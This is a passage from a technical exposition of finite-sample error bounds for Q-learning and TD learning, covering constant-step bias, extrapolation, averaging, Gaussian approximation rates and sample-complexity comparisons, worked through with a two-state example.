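The error of Q-learning levels off above zero, which an upper bound alone cannot show. The bound's floor has nearly the right order in α, but its constant is far too large. In the two-state example, linearizing the update near Q* gives a long-run mean-square error between 0.14α and 0.52α for small α, while the theorem's floor is about 1.5 billion times α.

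The estimate keeps moving forever, but its distribution converges, which the bound alone does not show. Huo and colleagues proved this for linear recursions in which each data point depends on the previous one. Because of that dependence, the estimate alone is not a Markov chain, but the data and the estimate together are. This joint chain converges to a single stationary distribution at a geometric rate.

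They measured convergence in 2-Wasserstein distance, which pairs the outcomes of two distributions as closely as possible and takes the root of the average squared distance between them. The proof runs two learners from different starting points on the same data and shows that their estimates draw together. The standard proof, which shows that the chain of estimates can reach every region from every start, can fail here. If the step size and all the data are rational numbers, a rational starting estimate stays rational and an irrational one stays irrational, so two learners that start with one of each can never reach each other's estimates.

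The mean of the stationary distribution differs from x* by

αB₁ + α²B₂ + α³B₃ + …,

where the vectors B₁, B₂, … do not depend on α. Because this is an equality, a nonzero B₁ means that the offset is really there. For reversible chains, which look the same run forwards and backwards, Huo and colleagues bounded B₁ by a constant times (1−g)/g. The spectral gap g is near 0 for slowly mixing chains and equals 1 for independent data, so the offset is roughly proportional to α times the mixing time. Keeping only every tenth data point cuts the offset by about ten but uses ten times the data, much like dividing the step size by ten.

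Huo and colleagues also considered a version of tabular TD(0) that follows a trajectory but draws a separate next state from a simulator for each update. The visited states are as dependent as before, but the offset is exactly zero. On an ordinary trajectory, the next data point includes the next state used in the last update, so it carries information about that update's noise.

*Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) extended these results to asynchronous Q-learning. The difference between two learners on the same data no longer follows a linear recursion, so the convergence proof needed a new argument. When every state has a unique best action, the maximum selects that action whenever the estimate is close enough to Q*. The update is therefore linear in that region, and the offset is again αB plus a term of order α², up to logarithmic factors. The proof bounds the fourth moment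 of the error to show that time spent outside this region contributes only higher-order terms.

When actions tie, the offset can be of order √α instead. This happens because the target contains the larger of two estimates that each fluctuate by about √α, and their maximum is too high on average by a similar amount. *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* adds that, as the step size goes to zero, nonsmooth recursions behave like ones whose only noise is additive and Gaussian.

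### Combining two step sizes

Averaging alone leaves the offset in place, but a method called Richardson–Romberg extrapolation can cancel the part of it that is proportional to α. The user runs the algorithm with step sizes α and 2α, averages each run after an initial period, and computes

2 × (average at α) − (average at 2α).

The offsets αB₁ and 2αB₁ cancel, and an offset of order α² remains. Both runs can use the same data, so the method needs no extra samples.

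The effect is easy to compute for TD(0) in the two-state MDP that changes state on one step in twenty, where the true value of state 1 is 4.4079.

| Step sizes | Long-run mean of V(1) | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3796 | −0.0283 |
| 0.05 | 4.3934 | −0.0145 |
| 0.025 | 4.4006 | −0.0073 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 combined | 4.4073 | −0.0006 |
| 0.025 and 0.05 combined | 4.4077 | −0.0002 |

Halving the step size halves the offset of a single run and cuts the combination's offset to about a quarter. Huo and colleagues cancel the first m − 1 terms of the series by combining runs at m step sizes with suitable weights. Combining all three single runs in the table with weights 8/3, −2 and 1/3 leaves an offset below 0.00001.

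For linear recursions, the floor on the squared error is of order αt_α for a single estimate, α² for a long average and α⁴ for an extrapolation that combines two averages. Huo and colleagues tested these estimates on a random four-dimensional recursion with an eight-state chain, using 100 million steps and α = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The averages settled at errors roughly proportional to α, and extrapolation reduced those errors. When they replaced the chain with independent draws from the same distribution, the error of the averages tended to zero.

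Extrapolation cancels the offset only if its weights match the power of α in the offset. The weights 2 and −1 remove only about 41% of an offset proportional to √α. Weights of about 3.41 and −2.41 would cancel it. The right weights depend on whether any actions tie, and a user who doesn't know Q* cannot be sure of that.

### Averaging with shrinking steps

A learner can avoid both the permanent offset and the tuning of α by averaging the estimates while the steps shrink. Polyak–Ruppert averaging, which David Ruppert and Boris Polyak proposed independently around 1990, runs the algorithm with steps of order 1/k^ξ for some ξ between 1/2 and 1 and reports

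Q̄_n = (Q₁ + … + Q_n)/n.

The individual tables still fluctuate by about the square root of the step size, but much of this fluctuation cancels in the average. For Q-learning with a unique optimal policy, √n(Q̄_n − Q*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

Σ = G⁻¹S(G⁻¹)ᵀ, where G = N(I − γP*).

Here N is the diagonal matrix of visit probabilities, and P* gives the transitions between state–action pairs under the optimal policy. S is a diagonal matrix with entries p(s, a)γ² Var(V*(s′)), the variance of the noise at Q*. Neither α nor ξ appears in Σ, so the average reaches an error of order 1/√n even when φ₂ is unknown.

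In the two-state example, the formula gives Q̄_n(1,1) a standard deviation of about 3.2/√n. After 10,000 steps, the usual 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard deviations on each side is ±0.063. A mean-square bound cannot give such an interval because it limits the size of the error without describing its distribution.

Constant steps make these intervals unreliable in long runs. Zhang and Xie proved that averages of constant-step Q-learning are also approximately normal, but centered on the long-run mean rather than Q*. TD(0) has the same problem in the slowly switching example. With α = 0.05, the half-width of a 95% interval for V(1) shrinks to the size of the offset, 0.0145, after about 700,000 steps. The interval then covers the true value only half the time, and after four times as many steps it almost never does. Extrapolation with α = 0.1 delays the drop to 50% coverage until nearly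 400 million steps.

### How fast does the average become normal?

The normal limit is an asymptotic result, so using it after n steps requires a bound on how far the distribution of the average is from normal. Liu (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Asynchronous Averaged Q-Learning*, proved the first such bound for Q-learning. The Wasserstein distance between √n(Q̄_n − Q*) and its normal limit is at most of order

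√(SA) / (n^(1/6) p_min² (1−γ)³),

up to logarithms, for ξ = 2/3 and n ≥ (p_min(1−γ))^(−12). In the two-state example, that minimum is 1.7 × 10¹⁹ steps. The theorem excludes constant steps because they do not tend to zero, and steps of order 1/k because they shrink too quickly relative to their own size. These are classical sufficient conditions for averaging, and normal limits can hold without them, as Zhang and Xie's result shows.

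Wasserstein distance controls coverage probabilities only indirectly. Rubtsov, Samsonov and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Approximation for Asynchronous Q-learning*, bounded the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same box, a set with one interval for each table entry. This difference is the coverage error of simultaneous confidence intervals. Their rate is log⁴(nSA)/n^(1/6), again with ξ = 2/3, so the size of the table enters only through logarithms. The proof assumes a unique optimal policy with a positive gap between the best and second-best action in every state. Even with a leading constant of 1, the bound for a table with four entries falls below 1 only at about 10⁴⁹ steps, so it is useful for showing how the error scales rather than for computing its size.

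In November 2026 the rate in Wasserstein distance improved to n^(−1/4), and a matching lower bound showed that the exponent cannot improve further. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian Approximation for Q-Learning*, bounded the distance by a constant times

n^(−1/4) + n^(ξ−1) + n^(1/2−ξ),

up to logarithms.

The first term is the error from treating a weighted sum of the noise at Q* as normal. The second arises because the last samples have too little time to affect the average fully. A sample takes about n^ξ steps to have its full effect, so roughly a fraction n^(ξ−1) of the samples count for less than they should. The covariance at step n therefore differs from Σ by a similar fraction. The third term comes from the nonlinearity of the maximum and from the offset, which is of order α_k at step k and is magnified by the factor √n. Smaller steps reduce the offset but make late samples count for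 less, and these two effects balance at ξ = 3/4.

The earlier n^(−1/6) proofs replaced each sample's exact weight with its limit and bounded the mean-square difference between the two sums. This gives an error term of order n^((ξ−1)/2), so the error terms balance at ξ = 2/3. Liu kept the exact weights and compared the two covariance matrices directly, which reduces that term to order n^(ξ−1).

For the lower bound, Liu constructed an MDP with two states, one action and γ = 0.8. With one action there is no maximum to take, so Q-learning coincides with TD(0), and the offset must come from the trajectory. The offset's leading term is α_k times (0.220, −0.091). No fixed ξ between 1/2 and 1 gives a rate faster than n^(−1/4) on this MDP. The offset can still have little effect on a confidence interval's coverage. With steps 15/(k+40)^(3/4), its leading term in the first entry is about 0.15 standard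 deviations of the average after a million steps. A nominal 95% interval would then cover the true value about 94.7% of the time, but it would miss on one side twice as often as on the other.

Independent samples remove this offset. For synchronous Q-learning, Liu proved a rate of n^(−1/2) with ξ = 1/2, again with a matching lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

| Result | Sampling | Distance | Best ξ | Rate, up to logarithms |
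|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, 2025 | One trajectory | Wasserstein | 2/3 | n^(−1/6) |
| Rubtsov and colleagues | One trajectory | Probabilities of boxes | 2/3 | n^(−1/6) |
| Liu, 2026 | One trajectory | Wasserstein | 3/4 | n^(−1/4) |
| Liu, 2026 | Simulator | Wasserstein | 1/2 | n^(−1/2) |

In the last row, n counts iterations, not samples. The 2026 theorems also do not specify how their bounds depend on the size of the table, the horizon and p_min, so they do not show which kind of sampling is better for a given number of samples.

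Both 2026 theorems on Wasserstein distance exclude some common problems. They assume that no state has more than one optimal action and that the value of the next state is random after every state–action pair, which rules out deterministic transitions.

The sharper rate helps less with confidence intervals, because converting a Wasserstein bound into a bound on coverage generally means taking its square root. This turns n^(−1/4) into n^(−1/8), which is slower than the rate Rubtsov and colleagues prove directly. They suggest that n^(−1/4) is also the best rate for boxes and could be proved by keeping the exact weights, as Liu later did for Wasserstein distance.

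A practical interval also needs an estimate of Σ, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities and on Q*. Rubtsov and colleagues list three standard approaches. A plug-in method estimates each part of the formula from data. The batch-means method divides the run into blocks and uses the spread of the block averages. A multiplier bootstrap reruns the updates with random weights and measures how much the result varies, without estimating Σ. Rubtsov and colleagues leave to future research a finite-sample proof that the bootstrap works for asynchronous Q-learning.

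## How many samples does the bound require for Q-learning?

The general theorem applies to asynchronous Q-learning with contraction factor β = 1 − p_min(1−γ), growth constants A = 3 and B = 1, and dimension d = SA, the number of table entries. For an average error of ε, the bound then requires on the order of 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁵p_min³) samples, ignoring logarithms and the speed of mixing. The hidden constants are too large for the bound to be useful in planning a run, but it does show how the number of samples scales with ε, γ and p_min.

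### The theorem with its constants

Under the conditions already given for the Q-learning recursion, Chen and colleagues require the constant step size to satisfy

αt_α ≤ (1−β)² / (8208 e log(SA)),

where t_α is the mixing time of the chain of transitions. Then, for every k ≥ t_α,

E‖Q_k − Q*‖² ≤ C₁ (1 − (1−β)α/2)^(k − t_α) + [912 e log(SA) / (1−β)²] (3‖Q*‖ + 1)² αt_α,

with C₁ = 3(‖Q₀ − Q*‖ + ‖Q₀‖ + 1)². The journal version uses the mixing time of the chain of states plus one, which is the same number.

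The numerical constants come from the maximum-norm bounds on φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. The 3 in C₁ is the bound on φ₁. The factor in square brackets is the bound on φ₃/φ₂, which is 456e log(SA)/(1−β) divided by (1−β)/2, or 912e log(SA)/(1−β)². The step-size condition contains the same ratio multiplied by A² = 9, which gives the constant 9 × 912 = 8208.

### From the error bound to a sample count

A mean-square error of at most ε² guarantees an average error of at most ε, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Suppose each of the two terms may contribute ε²/2. The noise term then fixes the step size:

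αt_α = ε²(1−β)² / [1824 e log(SA) (3‖Q*‖ + 1)²].

This satisfies the step-size condition for every ε up to √2‖Q*‖. A table of zeros has an error of ‖Q*‖, so the condition holds for every ε that would improve on that table.

The initial error term falls to ε²/2 after about (2/((1−β)α)) log(2C₁/ε²) steps. Substituting the step size gives

k ≈ 3648 e log(SA) (3‖Q*‖ + 1)² t_α log(2C₁/ε²) / [ε²(1−β)³].

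Since 1 − β = p_min(1−γ), the factor (1 − β)³ in the denominator contributes three powers each of 1/p_min and 1/(1−γ). The other two powers of 1/(1−γ) come from ‖Q*‖², because ‖Q*‖ can be as large as 1/(1−γ).

| Source | Factor | Powers of 1/p_min | Powers of 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decay of the initial error | 2/((1−β)α) | 1 | 1 |
| Noise accumulating while old noise decays | 1/φ₂ | 1 | 1 |
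| Smoothing of the maximum norm | φ₃ | 1 | 1 |
| Size of Q* | (3‖Q*‖ + 1)² | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 5 |

The number of samples the bound requires scales with the accuracy ε as log²(1/ε)/ε². One logarithm comes from the initial error and the other from t_α, which grows as the step size shrinks.

The published sample complexity omits the speed of mixing as a constant, although t_α multiplies the required number of steps. If the state in the two-state example changes on only one step in twenty, p_min is still 1/4, but t_α rises from 2 to 265 at the step size needed for a root-mean-square error of 1. The required number of steps rises about 180-fold, almost entirely because of the increase in t_α.

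Step sizes that shrink like 1/k give the same powers. With α_k = 4/((1−β)(k+h)) and a large enough h, the noise term is of order log(SA)‖Q*‖²t_k/((1−β)³k). The user doesn't have to choose ε in advance, but still has to know β.

### Noise that arrives only on visits

Two of the three powers of 1/p_min come from the method of proof. The first comes from measuring the noise by its norm. The learner updates some entry at every step, so the largest entry of the noise vector can be full-size every time. The proof therefore adds a term of order α² at every step, even though any particular entry receives sampling noise only when the learner visits it.

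The effect is easiest to see for a single entry whose target is pure noise, with mean zero and variance σ². Suppose the learner visits the entry with probability p at each step, independently of the past. Each visit multiplies the entry's mean square by (1−α)² and adds α²σ², and a step without a visit leaves it unchanged. The mean square settles at ασ²/(2−α), or about ασ²/2 when α is small, for every positive p, because rare visits slow the decay of old noise and the arrival of new noise equally.

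If the calculation instead adds α²σ² at every step but applies the decay only on visits, it gives about ασ²/(2p), which is 40 times too large for an entry that the learner visits once in 40 steps. The Lyapunov proof has the same mismatch, which puts a factor of 1/p_min into the noise floor.

The second avoidable power comes from smoothing, because the noise constant φ₃ grows like 1/(1−β).

The remaining power reflects the wait between visits to the rarest pair. The leading term of Peng's 2026 bound has only this one power.

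### Six trillion updates for four entries

In the two-state example, SA = 4, γ = 0.9, p_min = 1/4 and ‖Q*‖ = 7.75. With the Q-table initialized to zero, C₁ = 3 × 8.75² = 229.7. For a root-mean-square error of 1, the sample count has the following factors.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| 3648 e log 4 | 13,747 |
| (3 × 7.75 + 1)² | 588.06 |
| t_α | 2 |
| log(2 × 229.7) | 6.13 |
| 1/0.025³ | 64,000 |
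| Product | 6.3 × 10¹² |

The theorem therefore guarantees this accuracy only after about six trillion updates, which would take 73 days at a million updates per second.

The two terms of the bound confirm the result. The noise term is 6.47 × 10⁹ times α, so it equals 0.5 at α = 7.73 × 10⁻¹¹, well below the largest permitted step size of 1.01 × 10⁻⁸. At this α, the initial error term shrinks by a fraction 0.0125α = 9.66 × 10⁻¹³ per step. Reducing it from 229.7 to 0.5 takes ln(229.7/0.5)/(9.66 × 10⁻¹³) = 6.3 × 10¹² steps.

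Greater accuracy costs slightly more than 1/ε² suggests, because the logarithm also grows.

| Root-mean-square error | Step size | Updates required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.3 × 10¹² |
| 0.25 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

A tighter calculation lowers these counts only modestly. The first count falls to 4.4 × 10¹² if the noise term is allowed 88% of the squared error instead of half. With the even split, it falls to 8.8 × 10¹¹ if we use the exact values of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ for this example instead of the theorem's general bounds on them. The shrinking schedule above needs about 4.5 × 10¹³ steps.

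### Why the algorithm is much faster

Q-learning itself needs roughly a thousand steps here, so the theorem's count is about six billion times too high. With α = 0.1, the expected updates alone reduce the error from 7.75 to 0.61 in 1,000 steps, and the long-run fluctuations near Q* have a mean square of at most about 0.05. Together these give a root-mean-square error of about 0.65.

Most of that factor comes from the step size. Keeping the theorem's noise term below 0.5 requires α to be about 1.3 billion times smaller than 0.1. The remaining factor of about five comes from a decay rate half the true one and from the large starting constant C₁.

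The noise term is so large mainly because it multiplies several worst-case factors. It allows for noise of size 3‖Q*‖ + 1 = 24.25, while the targets at Q* are off by only 0.225, and squaring this ratio gives a factor of about 12,000. The allowance for dependent samples contributes another factor of more than 100, although successive pairs in this example are independent. Smoothing the maximum norm increases the term further.

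Shifting the rewards shows that the required number of samples has little to do with the learner's behavior. Subtracting 0.725 from every reward lowers every entry of Q* by 7.25. If the starting table is also 7.25 lower, every later table is too, so the errors do not change. But the new Q* has entries 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, so (3‖Q*‖ + 1)² falls from 588 to 6.25.

The theorem's proof still applies because it only requires rewards between −1 and 1. C₁ rises to 768 because the starting table is now further from zero, but the required number of updates falls almost eightyfold, to 8.1 × 10¹⁰, for the same algorithm on the same data. In general, after the best such shift, the largest absolute entry of Q* is half the difference between its largest and smallest entries. That difference can be of order 1/(1−γ), so shifting does not improve the worst-case dependence on the horizon.

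### Earlier bounds on the expected error

The main earlier results of this kind are by Carolyn Beck and R. Srikant, who studied Q-learning with constant step sizes in *Error bounds for constant step-size Q-learning* (2012) and in a 2013 conference paper, *Improved upper bounds on the expected error in constant step-size Q-learning*. For a single trajectory, their sample complexity is of order

t_cover³ SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²),

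up to logarithms, where t_cover is the cover time. The step size behind it is of order (1−γ)⁴ε²/(SA t_cover²). Two of the three cover times come from this small step size. The third appears because the learner may need a full cover time to update every entry once.

Chen and colleagues obtain the same dependence on ε and the horizon but replace t_cover³SA with 1/p_min³, which they describe as an improvement by a factor of at least SA. In a Markov chain, the average time to return to the rarest pair is 1/p_min, so a learner that starts from the least favorable pair needs at least about that long to visit every pair. The cube of the cover time is therefore at least about 1/p_min³, which leaves the factor SA as the improvement.

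The gap is larger when many pairs are equally likely, because the last few pairs take a long time to appear. With a thousand equally likely, independent pairs, the average cover time is about 7,500 steps, while 1/p_min is 1,000. The older expression is then about 420,000 times the newer one, compared with about 36 times in the two-state example. These ratios omit numerical constants and the mixing time, which multiplies the newer bound but does not appear separately in the older one, so the improvement can be smaller than a factor of SA on a slowly mixing chain.

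The preprint's comparison with high-probability bounds is less convincing. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) had proved a high-probability bound with a better dependence on p_min. Chen and colleagues argued that this bound did not imply their mean-square result. When they integrated the bound on the probability of each error size, they obtained a factor of SA times the length of the run, which made the resulting mean-square bound useless.

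But for small errors, the expression they integrated is far greater than 1, the maximum for a probability. Capping it at 1 turns the large factor into a logarithm. The conversion that uses the boundedness of Q-learning's error is even simpler, and the 2020 paper uses it to bound the mean error at the same order, up to logarithms. In the journal version of their paper, Chen and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with the best sample complexity then known for asynchronous Q-learning.

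### Large tables

The minimum visit probability p_min is at most 1/(SA), so the sample complexity grows at least as fast as (SA)³, even under a behavior policy that visits every state-action pair equally often. Both versions of the Lyapunov paper print the inequality for p_min reversed in the text, but their conclusion is correct.

The next table applies the theorem's constants to larger problems under favorable conditions: equal visits, γ = 0.9, ‖Q*‖ = 7.75, t_α = 2 and a target root-mean-square error of 1.

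| Table entries | Updates required |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3 × 10¹² |
| 8 | 7.6 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 6.6 × 10²³ |

Going from four entries to eight multiplies the required number of samples by 12, with a factor of 8 from the cubic term and 1.5 from log(SA). Larger tables often come with longer horizons, which increase the requirement further through the fifth power of 1/(1−γ). Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 can multiply it by 100,000.

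Uneven visits can increase the required number of updates more than a larger table does. If the behavior policy in the two-state example takes one of the actions in one state only 5% of the time, p_min falls from 0.25 to 0.025. The table still has four entries, but the bound now requires 6.3 × 10¹⁵ updates, a thousand times as many as before.

With a simulator, the comparable mean-square bounds require only SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors. Each synchronous iteration uses SA samples, but the operator contracts by γ, so p_min does not enter the decay rate, the accumulated noise or the smoothing constant. On a single trajectory, p_min multiplies 1−γ in all three. The trajectory bound is therefore larger by a factor of (SA)², even if the trajectory visits every state-action pair equally often. This factor is 16 for the four-entry table and 10⁸ for a table with 10,000 entries.

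## How far is that from the best possible rate for Q-learning?

The number of samples in the Lyapunov bound grows like H⁵/(p_min³ε²), where H = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. Sharper proofs for the same algorithm reduce this to H⁴/(p_minε²). Plain Q-learning cannot do better than H⁴, at least for small ε. Modified versions need only H³, which is close to the minimum for any method.

### Bounds for a single trajectory

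Qu and Wierman's 2020 theorem has one fewer power of 1/p_min than the Lyapunov bound. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* removed another power of 1/p_min and turned the mixing time from a multiplier into a separate term. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) then removed one power of the horizon. In October 2026, Peng replaced the mixing term with the hitting time h*, the largest expected time to get from one state–action pair to another when the trajectory is read backward.

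The last column of the table gives the value of each order for the two-state example at ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. In that example, H = 10, p_min = 1/4, h* = 4, and the chain of pairs has a mixing time t_mix of one step at precision 1/4.

| Result | Order of the number of samples | Two-state example |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Lyapunov bound | H⁵/(p_min³ε²) | 6.4 × 10⁶ |
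| Qu and Wierman | H⁵t_mix/(p_min²ε²) | 1.6 × 10⁶ |
| *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* | H⁵/(p_minε²) + H·t_mix/p_min | 4 × 10⁵ + 40 |
| Li and colleagues | H⁴/(p_minε²) + H·t_mix/p_min | 4 × 10⁴ + 40 |
| Peng | H⁴/(p_minε²) + h* | 4 × 10⁴ + 4 |

In the last three rows, slow mixing only adds a one-time term to the bound. If the state changes on only one step in twenty, t_mix rises to 7 and h* to 22. The second terms are then 280 and 22, which are still tiny compared with 40,000. Qu and Wierman's whole expression, however, grows sevenfold.

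Dependence between samples can slow Q-learning so little because the noise has mean zero given the past once the table equals Q*. Other recursions in the Lyapunov framework lack this property. In the one-number recursion with the slowly switching signal, dependence raised the long-run mean-square error from 0.0005 to 0.0094. No theorem that covers that recursion can limit the effect of the mixing time to a one-time delay.

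### Each entry on its own clock

The Lyapunov proof measures the noise in the whole table at every step, while the proof in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* follows each entry along the trajectory. An entry does not change between visits, so after k visits it is a weighted average of its k targets and its starting value. The target from the jth visit has weight α(1−α)^(k−j), and the starting value has weight (1−α)^k.

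The error in each target has two parts. One is the sampling noise that would remain even if the table equaled Q*. As in the previous section's single-entry calculation, this noise gives the entry a standard deviation of at most √α times that of a single target, however long the waits between visits. A Bernstein inequality, which bounds the probability of a large deviation in such a weighted sum, extends the result to all entries and all steps at once. Since p_min does not affect the size of this noise, two of the three powers of 1/p_min disappear.

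The other part is the error already in the current table at the next state. It is at most γ times the largest error in the table, and repeated bootstrapping can magnify the noise by a factor of H. A single target can be off by about H, so the error settles near √α·H², ignoring logarithms. Reaching accuracy ε therefore requires α of order ε²/H⁴. Each visit removes a fraction α/H of the remaining error, so every entry needs about H/α visits, and the rarest pair is visited about once every 1/p_min steps. Substituting for α gives a total of about H⁵/(p_minε²) steps.

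The proof also has to guarantee that the visits happen. It divides a run of T steps into frames of length

443 (t_mix/p_min) log(4SAT/δ),

which is long enough for every pair to receive at least half its expected visits with high probability. In the two-state example, with T = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01, a frame lasts about 38,000 steps, although each pair comes up once in four steps on average. The additive mixing term comes from these frames. The same paper also proves a version with the cover time in place of 1/p_min, of order t_cover·H⁵/ε².

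### The variance of returns

The estimate √α·H² treats every target along a trajectory as if it were as noisy as possible, but they cannot all be. For example, suppose a coin flip decides whether the learner receives a reward of 1 forever or nothing. The target before the flip differs from its mean by about H/2 whichever way the coin lands, but the targets after the flip have no noise.

The discounted return from any state lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. Under the optimal policy, this variance is the sum of the variances of the targets at each step, with the target t steps ahead weighted by γ²ᵗ. If the total is of order H² and is spread over about H steps, each step has a standard deviation of order √H. The standard deviations then add up to order H^(3/2) instead of H².

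Earlier proofs could not use this fact because, at every step, they replaced the error arriving from the next state with the largest error in the table, which discarded the information about where the error came from. Li and colleagues keep the full expression, expand it over many steps and bound the total. The error then settles near √α·H^(3/2), so the step size α can be of order ε²/H³, and the number of samples falls to H⁴/(p_minε²).

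In the two-state example, every target has a standard deviation of 0.225, so the discounted sum of the standard deviations is 2.25. The cruder estimate gives an upper bound of 100 on this sum. Peng proves a bound of √2·H^(3/2), about 45 here, for every policy, not just the optimal one. This generality matters because errors in Q-learning can spread through whichever action currently looks best.

### Two envelopes

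Peng's proof encloses the table between two fixed ones. With P* for the transitions between pairs under an optimal policy, they satisfy

Q⁺ = T(Q⁺) + b and q⁻ = r + γP*q⁻ − b,

where b(s, a) is a high-probability bound on the noise in that entry. The upper envelope Q⁺ lies above Q*, and the lower envelope q⁻ lies below it.

A table of zeros starts below Q⁺. As long as the table stays below Q⁺, each new target is at most what it would be if Q⁺ were the current table. The weighted average of those hypothetical targets exceeds its mean by at most b, and its mean is at most T(Q⁺) = Q⁺ − b, so the updated entry is still below Q⁺. By induction, the table stays below Q⁺ until the end of the run. Because Q⁺ does not depend on the data, standard inequalities for sums of zero-mean terms are enough to bound the average's deviation from its mean, even though the update contains a maximum.

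The theorem requires both envelopes to be within ε/2 of Q*, and the variance bound above ensures this for a step size of order ε²/H³. In the two-state example with ε = 1, the prescribed step size puts the envelopes only about 0.015 from Q*, well within the required 0.5.

The lower side also has to account for the initial error. Peng considers two TD-style learners that use the same data as Q-learning but evaluate a fixed optimal policy. One starts from zero and the other from H in every entry. Q-learning stays above the first, because the maximum over actions is at least the value of the optimal action, and the second stays above q⁻. Q-learning can therefore fall below q⁻ by at most the gap between the two learners, which starts at H and shrinks.

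### Reading the trajectory backward

Peng bounds the gap by tracing it back in time. Whenever the learners update an entry, the new gap there combines the old gap in the same entry, with weight 1−α, and the gap at the next state's optimal action, with weight αγ. The remaining weight, α(1−γ), is lost.

A particle moving backward through the data represents this history. Each time the reversed trajectory reaches the particle's state-action pair, the particle stays with probability 1−α, moves to the next state's optimal pair with probability αγ, or is removed with probability α(1−γ). The probability that it reaches the start of the data equals the fraction of the initial gap that remains.

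The particle moves about H times before dying, and after each move it has to wait for the reversed trajectory to find it. If every wait could be as long as h*, the total would be of order H·h*. The additive mixing terms in the earlier bounds contain the same factor of H. Peng removes it with an identity for hitting times. The time to go from one state to another in the reversed chain equals the time to go back in the forward chain, plus the difference between two numbers that depend only on the states. Over many moves these differences cancel, leaving at most h* in total, while the forward times average no more than about 1/p_min each. The expected lifetime is therefore at most

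4( H/(αp_min) + h* ).

Hitting times remain finite when mixing times do not. In Peng's nearly alternating example, the learner switches between two states at each step, except for a small probability κ of staying put, and picks one of two actions by coin flip. From any state-action pair, the other action in the same state takes the longest to reach on average. It takes an average of two returns to the state, or 4 steps, so h* is 4 for every κ between 0 and 1/4.

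The mixing time, however, grows like 1/κ. For κ = 0.001 it is 347 steps, and with H = 10 the term H·t_mix/p_min is 13,880. At κ = 0 the chain is periodic and the mixing time is infinite. The earlier theorems then do not apply, but Peng's bound is unchanged.

### Step sizes without unknown quantities

The constant step sizes in these theorems must be set according to the target accuracy. Qu and Wierman's step sizes shrink over time and do not depend on the target accuracy, but both kinds depend on properties of the chain that the user rarely knows. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* gives a schedule that estimates p_min from visit counts and lowers the step size in stages. The final estimate is the Q-table from the last change of step size.

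Peng uses the first half of a fixed budget only to count visits. These counts determine a constant step size for a fresh run on the second half, and the final Q-table of that run achieves the same order as before. However, the rule's constants are so large that, in the two-state example, it returns its maximum step size, 1/H = 0.1, unless each half of the budget is at least about five billion steps long. With smaller budgets, more data do not reduce the fluctuations around Q*.

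### Why plain Q-learning needs H⁴

The remaining inefficiency comes from the maximum in the target. When two estimates fluctuate around the same value, the larger one is too high on average, and bootstrapping feeds the excess back into both estimates. Li and colleagues use this overestimation to prove a lower bound on a four-state MDP. In the important state, two identical actions each give a reward of 1, keep the learner there with probability (4γ−1)/(3γ), and otherwise send it to a state without further rewards.

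For γ = 0.9, both actions are worth 7.5. With independent samples from a simulator and a small constant step size α, the maximum of the two estimates exceeds their average by about 0.51√α. This excess is multiplied by 7.5 because it feeds back into the state's own targets, so the estimated value is too high by about 3.8√α. For γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives 129√α.

Keeping the overestimate below 0.1 therefore requires a step size α of 0.0007 in the first case and 0.0000006 in the second. The time for the initial error to fade is proportional to H/α, so it grows roughly as the fourth power of the horizon H, increasing by a factor of about 11,000 when H is ten times larger.

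Li and colleagues' theorem covers synchronous Q-learning that starts from zero, with γ ≥ 3/4 and with either constant steps or steps 1/(1 + c(1−γ)t) for any c > 0. After T iterations, the mean-square error in some state's value is at least a constant times

H⁴/(T log²T),

provided T is at least a constant times H². Very small steps leave too much of the initial error, and very large ones leave too much variance. With steps in between, the overestimation remains. A problem with a single action per state has no maximum, and H³ is then enough.

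The corresponding lower bound for a single trajectory is narrower. As Peng states it, the mean-square error after n steps is at least a constant times H⁴/(p_min n log³n) on some MDP with four states. The bound assumes that the learner starts from zero and uses a constant step size, that γ is at least 0.95, that p_min is small, and that n is at least a constant times H⁷log³(n)/p_min.

In runs that long, the lower bound on the mean-square error is below about 1/H³, so it rules out a better rate only when the target error is below roughly H^(−3/2), or 0.001 at H = 100. Peng extended the result to constant step sizes chosen after a preliminary look at the trajectory, but not to step sizes that keep adapting during learning.

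The upper bound's dependence on the hitting time also has a matching lower bound, which holds for any step sizes between 0 and 1 that do not depend on future data. Peng's example gives a reward of 1 everywhere, so every correct value is H. An entry the learner has never visited is still zero, so its error is H. For every allowed h*, one can choose the transitions and the behavior policy so that some pair remains unvisited after T steps with probability at least exp(−8T/h*). Getting the error below H with failure probability at most δ therefore takes at least (h*/8) log(1/δ) steps. The two lower bounds use different MDPs, and Peng combines them only for classes of problems that allow hitting times of at least 2H/p_min.

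### Positive and negative errors

Overestimation suggests that errors above Q* should be harder to remove than errors below it. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, bounds the two kinds separately by treating Q-learning as a switching linear system. Such a system multiplies its state by a matrix at each step, and the matrix can change from one step to the next. Each deterministic policy π supplies one matrix,

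A_π = I − αN(I − γP_π),

where N is the diagonal matrix of visit probabilities and P_π contains the transitions between pairs under π. The error in a state's estimated value always lies between the smallest and largest errors of its actions. The expected update therefore multiplies the error by a weighted average of these matrices, with weights that depend on the current table.

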